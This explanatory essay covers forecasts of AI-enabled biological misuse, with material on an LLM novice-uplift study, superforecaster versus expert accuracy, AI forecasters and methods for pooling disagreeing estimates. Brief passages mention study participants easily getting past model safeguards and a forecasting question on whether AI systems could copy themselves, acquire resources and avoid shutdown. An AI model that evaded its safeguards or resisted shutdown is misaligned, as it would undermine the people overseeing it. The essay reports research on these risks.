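AI helped much more when novices worked on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models, and the others had only the internet. Accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it.

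The study's main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.4.

Novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so many novices were not getting the best from the tools. AI generally helped novices, but on a long virology task those with AI did slightly worse than those without it. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for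 that task, which probably removed much of the advantage of searching with AI.

Nobody had forecast this study's results, so they can't be used to score any group. But they show how much AI's help to novices depends on the task. Forecasters of the laboratory trial expected AI to roughly double the novices' success rate, which is too high for the laboratory result and too low for the computer result. If a survey question about "uplift" doesn't name the task, respondents could have either laboratory or computer work in mind, and their answers would differ for that reason alone.

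In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication that they had trouble getting past the models' protections. The specialists in the 2025 survey expected safeguards and DNA screening to remove most of the added risk, but they were assuming stronger protections than those in the study, so this result doesn't contradict them. How well safeguards hold is one of the components that forecasters have not had to predict and then check.

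Both studies used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their trial to estimate the worst that the best models could do. After learning its result, Parry and colleagues' respondents forecast that 7% of the AI arm would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves, but in 2025 they overestimated how much that improvement helps a beginner in a laboratory. The new forecasts depend on both judgments, and the two errors would bias them in opposite directions, so past accuracy is little help in deciding whether 11% is too high or too low.

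### Accuracy across all the tournament questions

The 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament give the broadest comparison between the groups, covering biological and nuclear weapons, energy and climate technology as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size separates an average participant from one who does better than 57% of the others.

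Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. On a bell curve, that moves an average participant ahead of 84% of the others. The improvement was more than five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the third percentile, so knowledge or practice did matter.

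Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The combined forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters score well on such questions by predicting business as usual. A forecaster who gives an attack a small chance scores slightly worse for every year without one, even if the estimate is correct.

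The same problem makes it hard to tell a group's skill from its forecasting habits. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were closer than the domain experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the 0.32 million the superforecasters had expected and the experts' 0.60 million.

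In each of these examples, as in the four AI results and the laboratory trial, the superforecasters expected less to happen than the specialists did. They were more accurate than the specialists when the world changed less than people expected, and less accurate when it changed more. Someone who expected less of everything would have had the same record. The institute picked out AI and climate technology because the results were surprising, so the examples are not a fair sample of all the questions. They are still a good reason not to treat the superforecasters' success on the laboratory trial as proof that they understand laboratories, or their failure on AI as proof that they are poor forecasters.

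Job titles are a poor guide to accuracy. Virologists were the least accurate group on laboratory work, and biosecurity specialists' forecasts about a test of virology knowledge were off by years. AI specialists did better on AI questions, but the Metaculus crowd also did well on them. Weighting people by their accuracy on a particular component requires scores for that component, and nobody has those for most parts of the biological question.

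Scores on the resolved questions also do little to show who is right about the larger risks. In the tournament, accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of the larger risks, and Parry and colleagues found only a slight link. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among those 15.

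More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the domain experts at 9%. A yes would be strong further evidence for the experts' forecasts of AI progress, but a no would barely change the comparison, because both groups thought it far more likely.

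### AI forecasters

An analyst can now also put AI systems on the panel. By late 2026 the best of them were about as accurate as top human forecasters on yes-or-no questions that resolve fairly soon. On September 5, 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

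The best direct comparison comes from Metaculus, which has AI systems and a team of its strongest human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The Pros had led by between 8.9 and 20 points in four contests from 2024 to mid-2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026.

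In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the Pros by 12.08 points, although the best ten nearly tied with them. Pooling many weak forecasters with a few good ones made the combined forecast much worse. Metaculus can identify the good systems only because it has results on many questions, and nobody has such results for engineered epidemics.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 with its own test, ForecastBench. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it reported that the accuracy of the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also reached this level. The institute noted that its human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable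 over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison. The firm sells superforecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its points are reasonable. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise. The firm also pointed out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been given, so the model might just have been copying the market.

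*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested this objection across the whole benchmark. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market prices the forecasters had been shown, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The humans had also seen the prices, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but equal scores partly reflect both sides' good use of the same prices. Without the prices, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored barely better than someone who always answers 50%. Few questions about engineered epidemics have a well-traded price, so AI forecasters may be weaker on them than their rankings imply.

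The complaint about old human forecasts doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, because the Pros and the AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. But the comparison doesn't measure how well AI systems do on questions in the format used by the biosecurity surveys.

Those surveys depend on conditional forecasts. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's account, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems sometimes seemed not to fully understand the questions. The researchers the blog consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person, and they were preparing a new test to find out.

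AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI progress, as humans do. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten they had not found a simple fix. If a user tells an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly, it raises its answers to all AI-related questions without working out what would follow from that assumption.

Predictions about AI forecasting have also been a little too slow. In February 2026 the institute published a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Superforecasters were the most optimistic group on this question, the one area of AI where they are the specialists. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that extending the trend in AI scores had pointed to parity in November 2026. The institute reported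 parity in July, four months earlier. The superforecasters' forecast was about AI beating their score, so parity does not prove it wrong, but the 2028 date already looked too late five months after publication.

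## Why do the groups disagree, and does discussion close the gap?

The groups disagree partly because they know different things, start from different assumptions about unprecedented events, imagine different attackers and sometimes answer different questions. Months of discussion barely moved their estimates of long-run AI risk. Their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak came closer after respondents saw the result of a laboratory trial and one another's forecasts, but some people may simply have moved toward the group's view.

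### Different starting points

Superforecasters usually start from base rates, which are easier to find for some dangers than for others. Natural epidemics have a long record. Williams reports that most teams in the 2022 tournament put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Both groups gave much lower forecasts, mainly because medicine has improved. The superforecasters' median was 3.63% and the biorisk experts' was 8.14%.

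Williams knows of no past biological attack suspected of killing 100,000 people. Most forecasters therefore started from zero and used their judgment to decide how far above it to go. Another starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without to the historical record. After 80 years with no such attack, it gives a chance of one in 82, or 1.2% a year. Two people who accept the same history can therefore start anywhere from zero to about 1% a year before they consider AI.

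Astral Codex Ten argues that the groups agreed wherever there was clear past data and disagreed only about things that had never happened. The pathogen forecasts partly support this. The experts' median forecast for a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity was 2.2 times the superforecasters' for natural pathogens and 2.6 times for engineered ones, only a slightly larger gap. For engineered pathogens, the gap became very large only for extinction, so a lack of precedent seems to matter most for the most extreme outcomes.

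Ezra Karger, the lead author of the tournament's report, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the superforecasters may have given lower numbers because they know too little about the subject, or because the experts overestimate the dangers they study. Karger also points out that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. Knowing a lot about viruses is no reason to expect more danger from AI, so this pattern could reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is.

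People also differ in which outcome they treat as the default. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, compared people who were skeptical about extinction from AI with people who were concerned about it. The skeptics tended to list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group listed the things that must all go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps, each with an even chance of happening, the chance of disaster is 3% by the skeptics' method and 97% by the concerned group's.

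Forecasters can estimate the risk of biological misuse in two ways. Someone who follows a single attacker through each stage of an attack will find that any one attempt is likely to fail, because there are many stages to get through. Someone who considers all possible attackers over several decades will get a higher estimate, because defenders have to stop every attacker.

### Different facts

Even specialists disagree about basic facts. Olvera reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the skills and resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organization RAND started with about 100,000 university biologists and narrowed them to 6,000 to 10,000 people. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, including some in industry, and narrowed them to 40 to 70. Sharkey's lowest estimate is more than 80 times Montague's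 highest. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice unauthorized work.

The effect on the overall risk estimate would probably be smaller than 80-fold. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine that half of the novices in a repeat of the Active Site trial succeeded, instead of 5%. The median forecast of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 1.3%, so a tenfold rise in success produced about a fourfold rise in the forecast risk.

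The groups also disagree about how fast AI will progress. After the tournament, its organizers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would exist by 2070. According to Astral Codex Ten, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the AI experts' 3%. The experts' estimate would probably also rise under the same assumption, so disagreement about when such AI will arrive explains at most about half of the gap, measured as a ratio.

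### Different attackers

People who agree about what attackers could do may still disagree about what attackers want. In the tournament, many forecasters doubted that a state or terrorist group would choose a weapon it could not aim. Olvera's practitioners add that an attacker could not control the timing, and that vaccinating one's own side would reveal the plan. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, and argues that AI has not yet changed the choice of weapon much because it makes other kinds of attack easier too.

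Forecasters who gave higher estimates had other attackers in mind, such as a state without nuclear weapons that wants a deterrent, or a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. The practitioners' argument does not apply to the second kind of attacker, which would not see a weapon's uncontrollable spread as a drawback. The estimate therefore depends on how many such groups the forecaster thinks exist.

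Answers to the tournament's questions about states suggest that specialists had a more definite picture than superforecasters of which ones have biological weapons. Williams reports that the median biorisk expert expected 95% of a future expert panel to say that Russia had a biological weapons program at some point between 2022 and 2050, and 8.5% to say so of the United States. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 30%, closer to the middle in both cases, as one would expect from people who know less about these countries.

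### Different readings of the question

Some disagreement comes from people interpreting the same question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a question such as "how likely is a catastrophe if this event happens?" can reasonably mean either "what effect would the event have?" or "what would the event tell you about the world?" For example, strict AI rules might reduce the risk, but governments might pass them only because AI had become alarming. A forecaster could therefore approve of the rules and still estimate a higher risk assuming they pass.

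The same ambiguity could affect the 2025 biosecurity survey's forecasts of how far safeguards and mandatory DNA screening would reduce the risk. Forecasters who saw the new rules as a sign of danger would lower their risk estimates by less than those who considered only the rules' effect, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to require screening.

Conditional forecasts can also change with the time people spend on them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group to suppose that AI systems would cause two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. Under this assumption, the group's median estimate of an eventual AI catastrophe was 37% when participants had about ten minutes, and 17% when they had about an hour for a nearly identical question. Their median without the assumption was 25%, so the assumption raised the estimate in the short exercise and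 lowered it in the longer one. Even with an hour, individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

Readers can also misunderstand a survey. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of this project largely agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes from AI. If the question asked only about extinction, that person might look like a moderate.

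The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of the panel would later say that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario, then corrected it after a reader objected. The two differ because a panelist who was sure that 23% of colleagues would choose the scenario would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that all of them would.

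### What discussion should do

Two people who differ only in what they know should agree once they have shared it. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a strong version of this, that rational people who start with the same probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the theorem but questions whether real people start with the same probabilities. If they do not, even a perfect discussion can leave them far apart.

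Suppose two people both put the chance that a danger is real at 1%. One learns a fact that is five times as likely to be true if the danger is real as if it isn't, and moves to 4.8%. The other learns an independent fact that is three times as likely to be true if the danger is real, and moves to 2.9%. After they share these facts, both should move to 13%, which is higher than either earlier estimate.

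Suppose one group puts the probability of an event at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, and both learn a fact that is five times as likely to be true if the event will happen as if it won't. Their estimates rise to about 0.5% and 36%. Both groups have reasoned correctly and moved in the same direction, but the gap in percentage points has more than tripled.

### Discussion in the 2022 tournament

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, despite prizes for good arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think this is hard to explain if people were weighing the evidence rationally. It is easier to explain if people were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions whose answers would not embarrass them soon. As evidence, they point out that the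 people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants may also have exchanged little information. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more concerned about AI than most, who thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey's main success was with one person who doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect.

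The organizers left catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the debate, so the tournament did not test whether discussion closes the gap on the worst biological outcomes. Participants did debate the questions about pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity, and at the end the experts' medians were still more than twice the superforecasters'.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project to address some of these weaknesses, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed worked together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, including nine superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers familiar with AI. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by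 2100.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

Discussion closed little of the gap. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that governments and the public had started paying to AI, rather than the discussion. At the end, the lowest estimate among the concerned participants (2.4%) was still above the highest among the skeptics (2%). The organizers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of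 how much AI experts in general disagree.

The project also aimed to find decisive near-term questions. From about 250 ideas, the researchers picked 33 for quick forecasts and developed a few of those further. The best question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar organization that tests AI would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by about one point, or 5%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the chance that the answer is no, which would reassure the concerned participant.

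Even open-minded skeptics could not have expected their estimates to change much. A person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%.

The skeptics and the concerned group each trusted their own kind of expert most. The skeptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if the typical superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If well-known AI safety researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but the skeptics' median would not change. Mixed panels will probably have the same problem, since showing superforecasters what specialists think may not change their minds.

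The two groups disagreed much less about misuse. The table shows their median estimates for several outcomes by 2100, from a survey that Rosenberg and colleagues ran during the project.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned ÷ skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
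| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

The skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that misuse would make life much worse. The groups' main disagreement was over whether AI systems would kill everyone without anyone intending it, which is separate from misuse. Part of the disagreement was about timing, because over the next thousand years the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a population crash or very low well-being at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%.

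The groups also agreed more about what to do than one would expect from their probability estimates. One skeptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, separates moral premises like this one from definitional, factual and causal ones. Moral views should affect how people respond to a probability, but not their estimate of it.

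Many adversarial collaborations fail to change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the answers of researchers who were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted in other such collaborations they had taken part in. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

### After the laboratory trial

The follow-up to Active Site's trial was closer to the question of misuse. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues gave the forecasters both the novices' results and everyone's forecasts. Of the original 77 people, 65 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers covered a noticeably narrower range.

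The median probably fell because novices did worse in the trial than most people had expected. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 26 lowered them and nine raised them. A split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time if people were equally likely to go up or down. But people lowered their outbreak estimates much less than their forecasts of what novices could do in a laboratory, so they must have thought that other things mattered more to the risk.

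The narrower range is harder to interpret, because people may merely have moved toward the group. If everyone interprets a new fact the same way, it multiplies all their odds by the same amount, so the ratio between high and low estimates barely changes when the risks are this small. The range would narrow if the people with the highest outbreak estimates had also expected the most from AI in the trial, since they would have had the most to correct. But Parry and colleagues found only a slight link between the two forecasts.

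Pressure to conform is therefore a plausible reason for much of the narrowing. It explains the fall in the median less well, because people moving toward the middle would have raised low answers about as often as they lowered high ones. The absence of the 12 people who did not return could also have affected the range if they held unusual views. A future survey could test for conformity by telling everyone the trial's result but showing other people's forecasts to only a randomly chosen half.

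### What to pool and what to report

Analysts should resolve different readings of the question before combining answers. Suppose one respondent answers 0.3% and counts laboratory accidents, while another answers 0.1% and excludes them. If both think accidents contribute 0.2 percentage points, they agree completely, but averaging their answers gives 0.2%, which misstates their shared view under either reading. A small pilot in which respondents explain how they read the question would catch many such problems, and the researchers could then reword the question and ask it again.

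Pooling estimates is useful when people have different information, but they should share what they know first. In the example of two people who both started at 1%, the average of their separate estimates is 3.9%, less than a third of the 13% they should reach together. The average is too low because each person's evidence adds to the other's. Researchers should also collect private answers before and after the discussion, along with reasons for any change, to tell learning from conformity.

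An average can mislead when people start from different assumptions. If one person estimates 0.1% and another 10%, the mean is about 5%, which neither believes, and it hides how much the result depends on an assumption that nobody can soon test. Reporting both numbers and the assumption behind each is more honest.

Specialists who disagree about how many people have the skills to carry out an attack can compare their evidence. There is much less evidence about how many of those people would want to kill indiscriminately, so estimates of that number depend more on each person's starting assumptions. An analyst who asks about ability and intent separately can pool the answers about ability and publish the full range of answers about intent.

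## Should each person or each group count equally?

Counting groups equally is usually safer than counting people equally when the groups differ a lot in size. People with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so the information a group provides grows more slowly than its size. But the result then depends on how the analyst defines the groups, and a few people in a small group can have a lot of influence. Most researchers who run panels avoid the choice by reporting each group's median separately.

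### The two pools

An analyst can make a person-weighted pool by averaging all the answers together, or a group-weighted pool by averaging the answers within each group and then averaging the group results.

Suppose 46 biosecurity specialists put the annual risk of some attack at 1%, 22 superforecasters put it at 0.1% and 10 machine learning researchers put it at 3%. These estimates are hypothetical, but the numbers of specialists and superforecasters match the 2025 biosecurity survey. Counting each person equally gives a mean of (46 × 1% + 22 × 0.1% + 10 × 3%) ÷ 78, or 1.0%. Counting each group equally gives (1% + 0.1% + 3%) ÷ 3, or 1.4%.

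Now suppose the organizers recruit 89 superforecasters, as the 2022 tournament did, and everyone's answer stays the same.

| Pool | With 22 superforecasters | With 89 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Person-weighted mean | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Person-weighted median | 1% | 0.1% |
| Person-weighted geometric mean | 0.60% | 0.26% |
| Group-weighted mean | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Group-weighted geometric mean | 0.67% | 0.67% |

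The person-weighted mean falls by two fifths and the median falls tenfold, even though nobody has new information about the risk. The median falls so far because superforecasters now make up more than half the list.

The number of people in each group often depends on who is easy to recruit. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and 54 superforecasters, and 147 experts (3%) and 38 superforecasters (70%) completed the survey. The researchers reached the superforecasters through existing connections, while most of the experts had no reason to expect the invitation. Counting each person equally would give superforecasters about a fifth of the weight, but that share would mostly reflect recruitment rather than the value of their judgments.

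### How much a bigger group adds

Suppose everyone in a group makes errors of about the same size, and let r be the correlation between any two members' errors. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, show that the average of n answers then has a mean squared error of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times one person's. If m people made unrelated errors, their average would have a mean squared error of 1/m times one person's. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

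effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, the 46 specialists count as 2.0 independent people and the 10 machine learning researchers count as 1.8. A group of any size counts as at most 1/r independent people.

| Correlation | 10 people | 22 people | 46 people | 89 people | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 46 | 89 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
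| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. As a result, an extra expert whose errors correlate with those of the existing experts usually adds very little, which *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains geometrically.

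Diebold and colleagues measured the correlation r in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists about growth and inflation since 1968. It was about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for growth. At those values, the survey's 40 or so participants are equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters on inflation and 1.2 on growth. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five to ten people.

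Biosecurity specialists' errors might be less correlated than those of economists, who all read the same official statistics. Nobody can calculate the specialists' r for epidemics, because that would require comparing many forecasts with what happened, so an r of 0.5 is a guess. If r is 0.1, the 46 specialists together count 1.6 times as much as the 10 machine learning researchers, which is still much less than the 4.6 times they would count if each person counted equally.

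The argument for group weighting needs one more condition, which is that people make errors more like those of their own group than like those of other groups. Call the correlation between people in different groups b. If everyone's errors are the same size, the weights that minimize the pool's expected squared error are proportional to

1 ÷ (r − b + (1 − r)/n)

Here r − b measures the mistakes that a group's members share with each other but not with outsiders. The term (1 − r)/n measures the members' individual mistakes that remain after averaging. Mistakes that everyone shares don't affect the weights, because no weighting can remove them. In the next table, r stays at 0.5 and b varies.

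| Correlation between groups | 46 specialists | 22 superforecasters | 10 machine learning researchers | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 34% | 32% | 1.3% |
| 0.45 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 28% | 13% | 1.0% |

When the correlations b and r are equal, the best weighting counts each person equally, so each group's weight is proportional to its size. But a small difference between b and r moves the best weights most of the way toward counting each group equally. With dozens of people in a group, their individual errors largely cancel out, and even a small shared error makes up most of what remains.

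The group labels may carry little information about misuse risk. Specialists and superforecasters gave almost the same median forecast for an epidemic in 2028, and answers varied enormously within each group. The 2026 economic survey also found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. These findings favor counting each person equally more strongly than the guess of r = 0.5 does, unless the groups agree because they share a mistake.

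### Panels with different types of forecaster

An organizer who has not yet recruited anyone can choose the mix of people instead of correcting for it afterwards. Lamberson and Page (2012) worked out the best mix for a panel that averages its members' forecasts in *Optimal Forecasting Groups*. In their model, people of the same type are equally accurate on average, and their errors have a higher covariance with each other than with the errors of other types. Covariance measures how far two people's errors move together, in the same units as squared error.

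Most members of a small panel should come from the most accurate group, but in a large panel, most should come from the group whose members' errors are least alike, even if each of them is less accurate.

For example, suppose type A forecasters each have a mean squared error of 1 and type B forecasters each have a mean squared error of 2, so A forecasters are individually better. The error covariance is 0.6 between any two A forecasters, 0.3 between any two B forecasters, and 0.1 between an A and a B.

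| Panel | Mean squared error of its average |
|---|---|
| 3 A | 0.73 |
| 2 A and 1 B | 0.62 |
| 1 A and 2 B | 0.67 |
| 20 A | 0.62 |
| 10 A and 10 B | 0.33 |
| 7 A and 13 B | 0.31 |
| 20 B | 0.39 |

The best panel of three has two A forecasters and one B, and it does at least as well as a panel of 20 A forecasters. The best panel of 20 has 13 B forecasters. Splitting that panel equally is nearly as good, which is somewhat reassuring for an analyst who doesn't know the covariances.

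Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015) extended this work to forecasters whose errors tend to go in one direction. They found that in large groups the trade-off between diversity and accuracy is linear, so a less accurate type of forecaster can be worth including if its members add enough diversity.

On a panel of 78 people, it therefore matters more which community's members make the least similar mistakes than which community is the most accurate. Most superforecasters start from base rates, and on AI progress they erred in the same direction. Biosecurity specialists come from more varied backgrounds, but they may read the same reports and attend the same workshops. Researchers could use the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament to estimate the covariances of members' errors on short-run forecasts, but it is much less certain that the results would hold for engineered epidemics.

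### Who draws the groups?

Many respondents fit more than one group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, 59% of the specialists reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, so an analyst could treat the specialists as one group, as the survey did, or as two or three.

Under group weighting, splitting a group in two doubles its weight relative to each other group. In the invented case, dividing the specialists into two groups that both estimate 1% raises their share of the weight from a third to a half and lowers the pooled mean from 1.4% to 1.3%. Dividing the superforecasters instead lowers the mean to 1.05%, and dividing the machine learning researchers, perhaps into company staff and academics, raises it to 1.8%. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could shift the pooled mean considerably by choosing which group to divide.

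The forecasts of Active Site's laboratory trial show how the choice of groups can change the average. For novices with only the internet, the superforecasters' median was 8%, and Parry and colleagues report a median of 20% for all the specialists combined. Averaging those two medians gives 14%. If the virologists, whose median was 30%, count separately from the biosecurity specialists, the average of the three groups' medians is between 15% and 23%, depending on where the biosecurity specialists' median fell between the other two.

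The median forecast of all 77 people was 12%, closer to the actual 6.6% than either average. Using three groups instead of two would have made the forecast worse, because the smallest group was also the least accurate. One trial can't show that this happens generally.

Weighting each person equally gives the same result however the analyst draws the groups, but only because it amounts to putting each respondent in a group of one. Any other rule with this property must therefore agree with person weighting, so its result will also change with how many people are recruited from each group.

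The best reply to this objection is that groups are used to account for shared mistakes, so shared mistakes should also determine where the boundaries go. Suppose an analyst divides the 46 specialists into two groups of 23, but the errors of all 46 still correlate at 0.5. Together they still provide only as much information as 2.0 independent people, so they should not get a second vote. Two groups deserve separate votes if they learned from different evidence or would be wrong for different reasons. Virologists and biosecurity policy researchers might qualify, while company staff and academics who trained in the same computer science departments might not.

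An analyst can limit manipulation by fixing the groups before seeing any answers and by also publishing the results for two or three other reasonable groupings. Someone who belongs to two groups can count as half a member of each.

### Small groups and arbitrary weights

In the invented case, each machine learning researcher has 4.6 times the influence of a specialist under group weighting. If one of the 10 researchers changes an answer from 3% to 30%, perhaps by misplacing a decimal point, the group-weighted mean rises from 1.4% to 2.3%, while the person-weighted mean rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%. Using the median inside each group would prevent this, but it would also ignore someone who had good reasons for 30%.

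The problem is more serious for the tournament's question about human extinction from an engineered pathogen, because the last survey had seven biorisk experts and 73 superforecasters. If every expert had forecast 1% and every superforecaster 0.01%, their groups' medians, the mean would be 0.10% with people weighted equally and 0.51% with groups weighted equally. The seven experts' forecasts would account for nearly all of the higher figure, although Williams warned that these experts may not represent their field.

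Counting people equally would only hide the experts' possible bias under the superforecasters' answers. It is better to correct the expert group itself. In the 2026 economic survey, the researchers weighted the economists so that the sample matched the people they had invited in years of experience and continent. This changed the growth forecasts a little and the long-run forecasts of labor force participation more, though by less than the uncertainty in the forecasts. They did not reweight the other groups, whose samples were smaller, and they caution that those results describe only the people who took part. Seven biorisk experts are too few to reweight, so the practical remedy is to recruit more or to give the group less than a full vote.

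Giving each group equal weight can be as arbitrary as giving each person equal weight. It implies that machine learning researchers and biosecurity specialists are equally good judges of the whole question, which few people would defend. The usual defense of equal weights is that estimated weights seldom do better. Elliott and Liao (2025) describe the long-standing puzzle that simple averages often beat weights fitted to past accuracy. They find that even the best possible weights may improve little on a simple average, and that when large gains are possible, the best approach is to discard some forecasts and average the rest.

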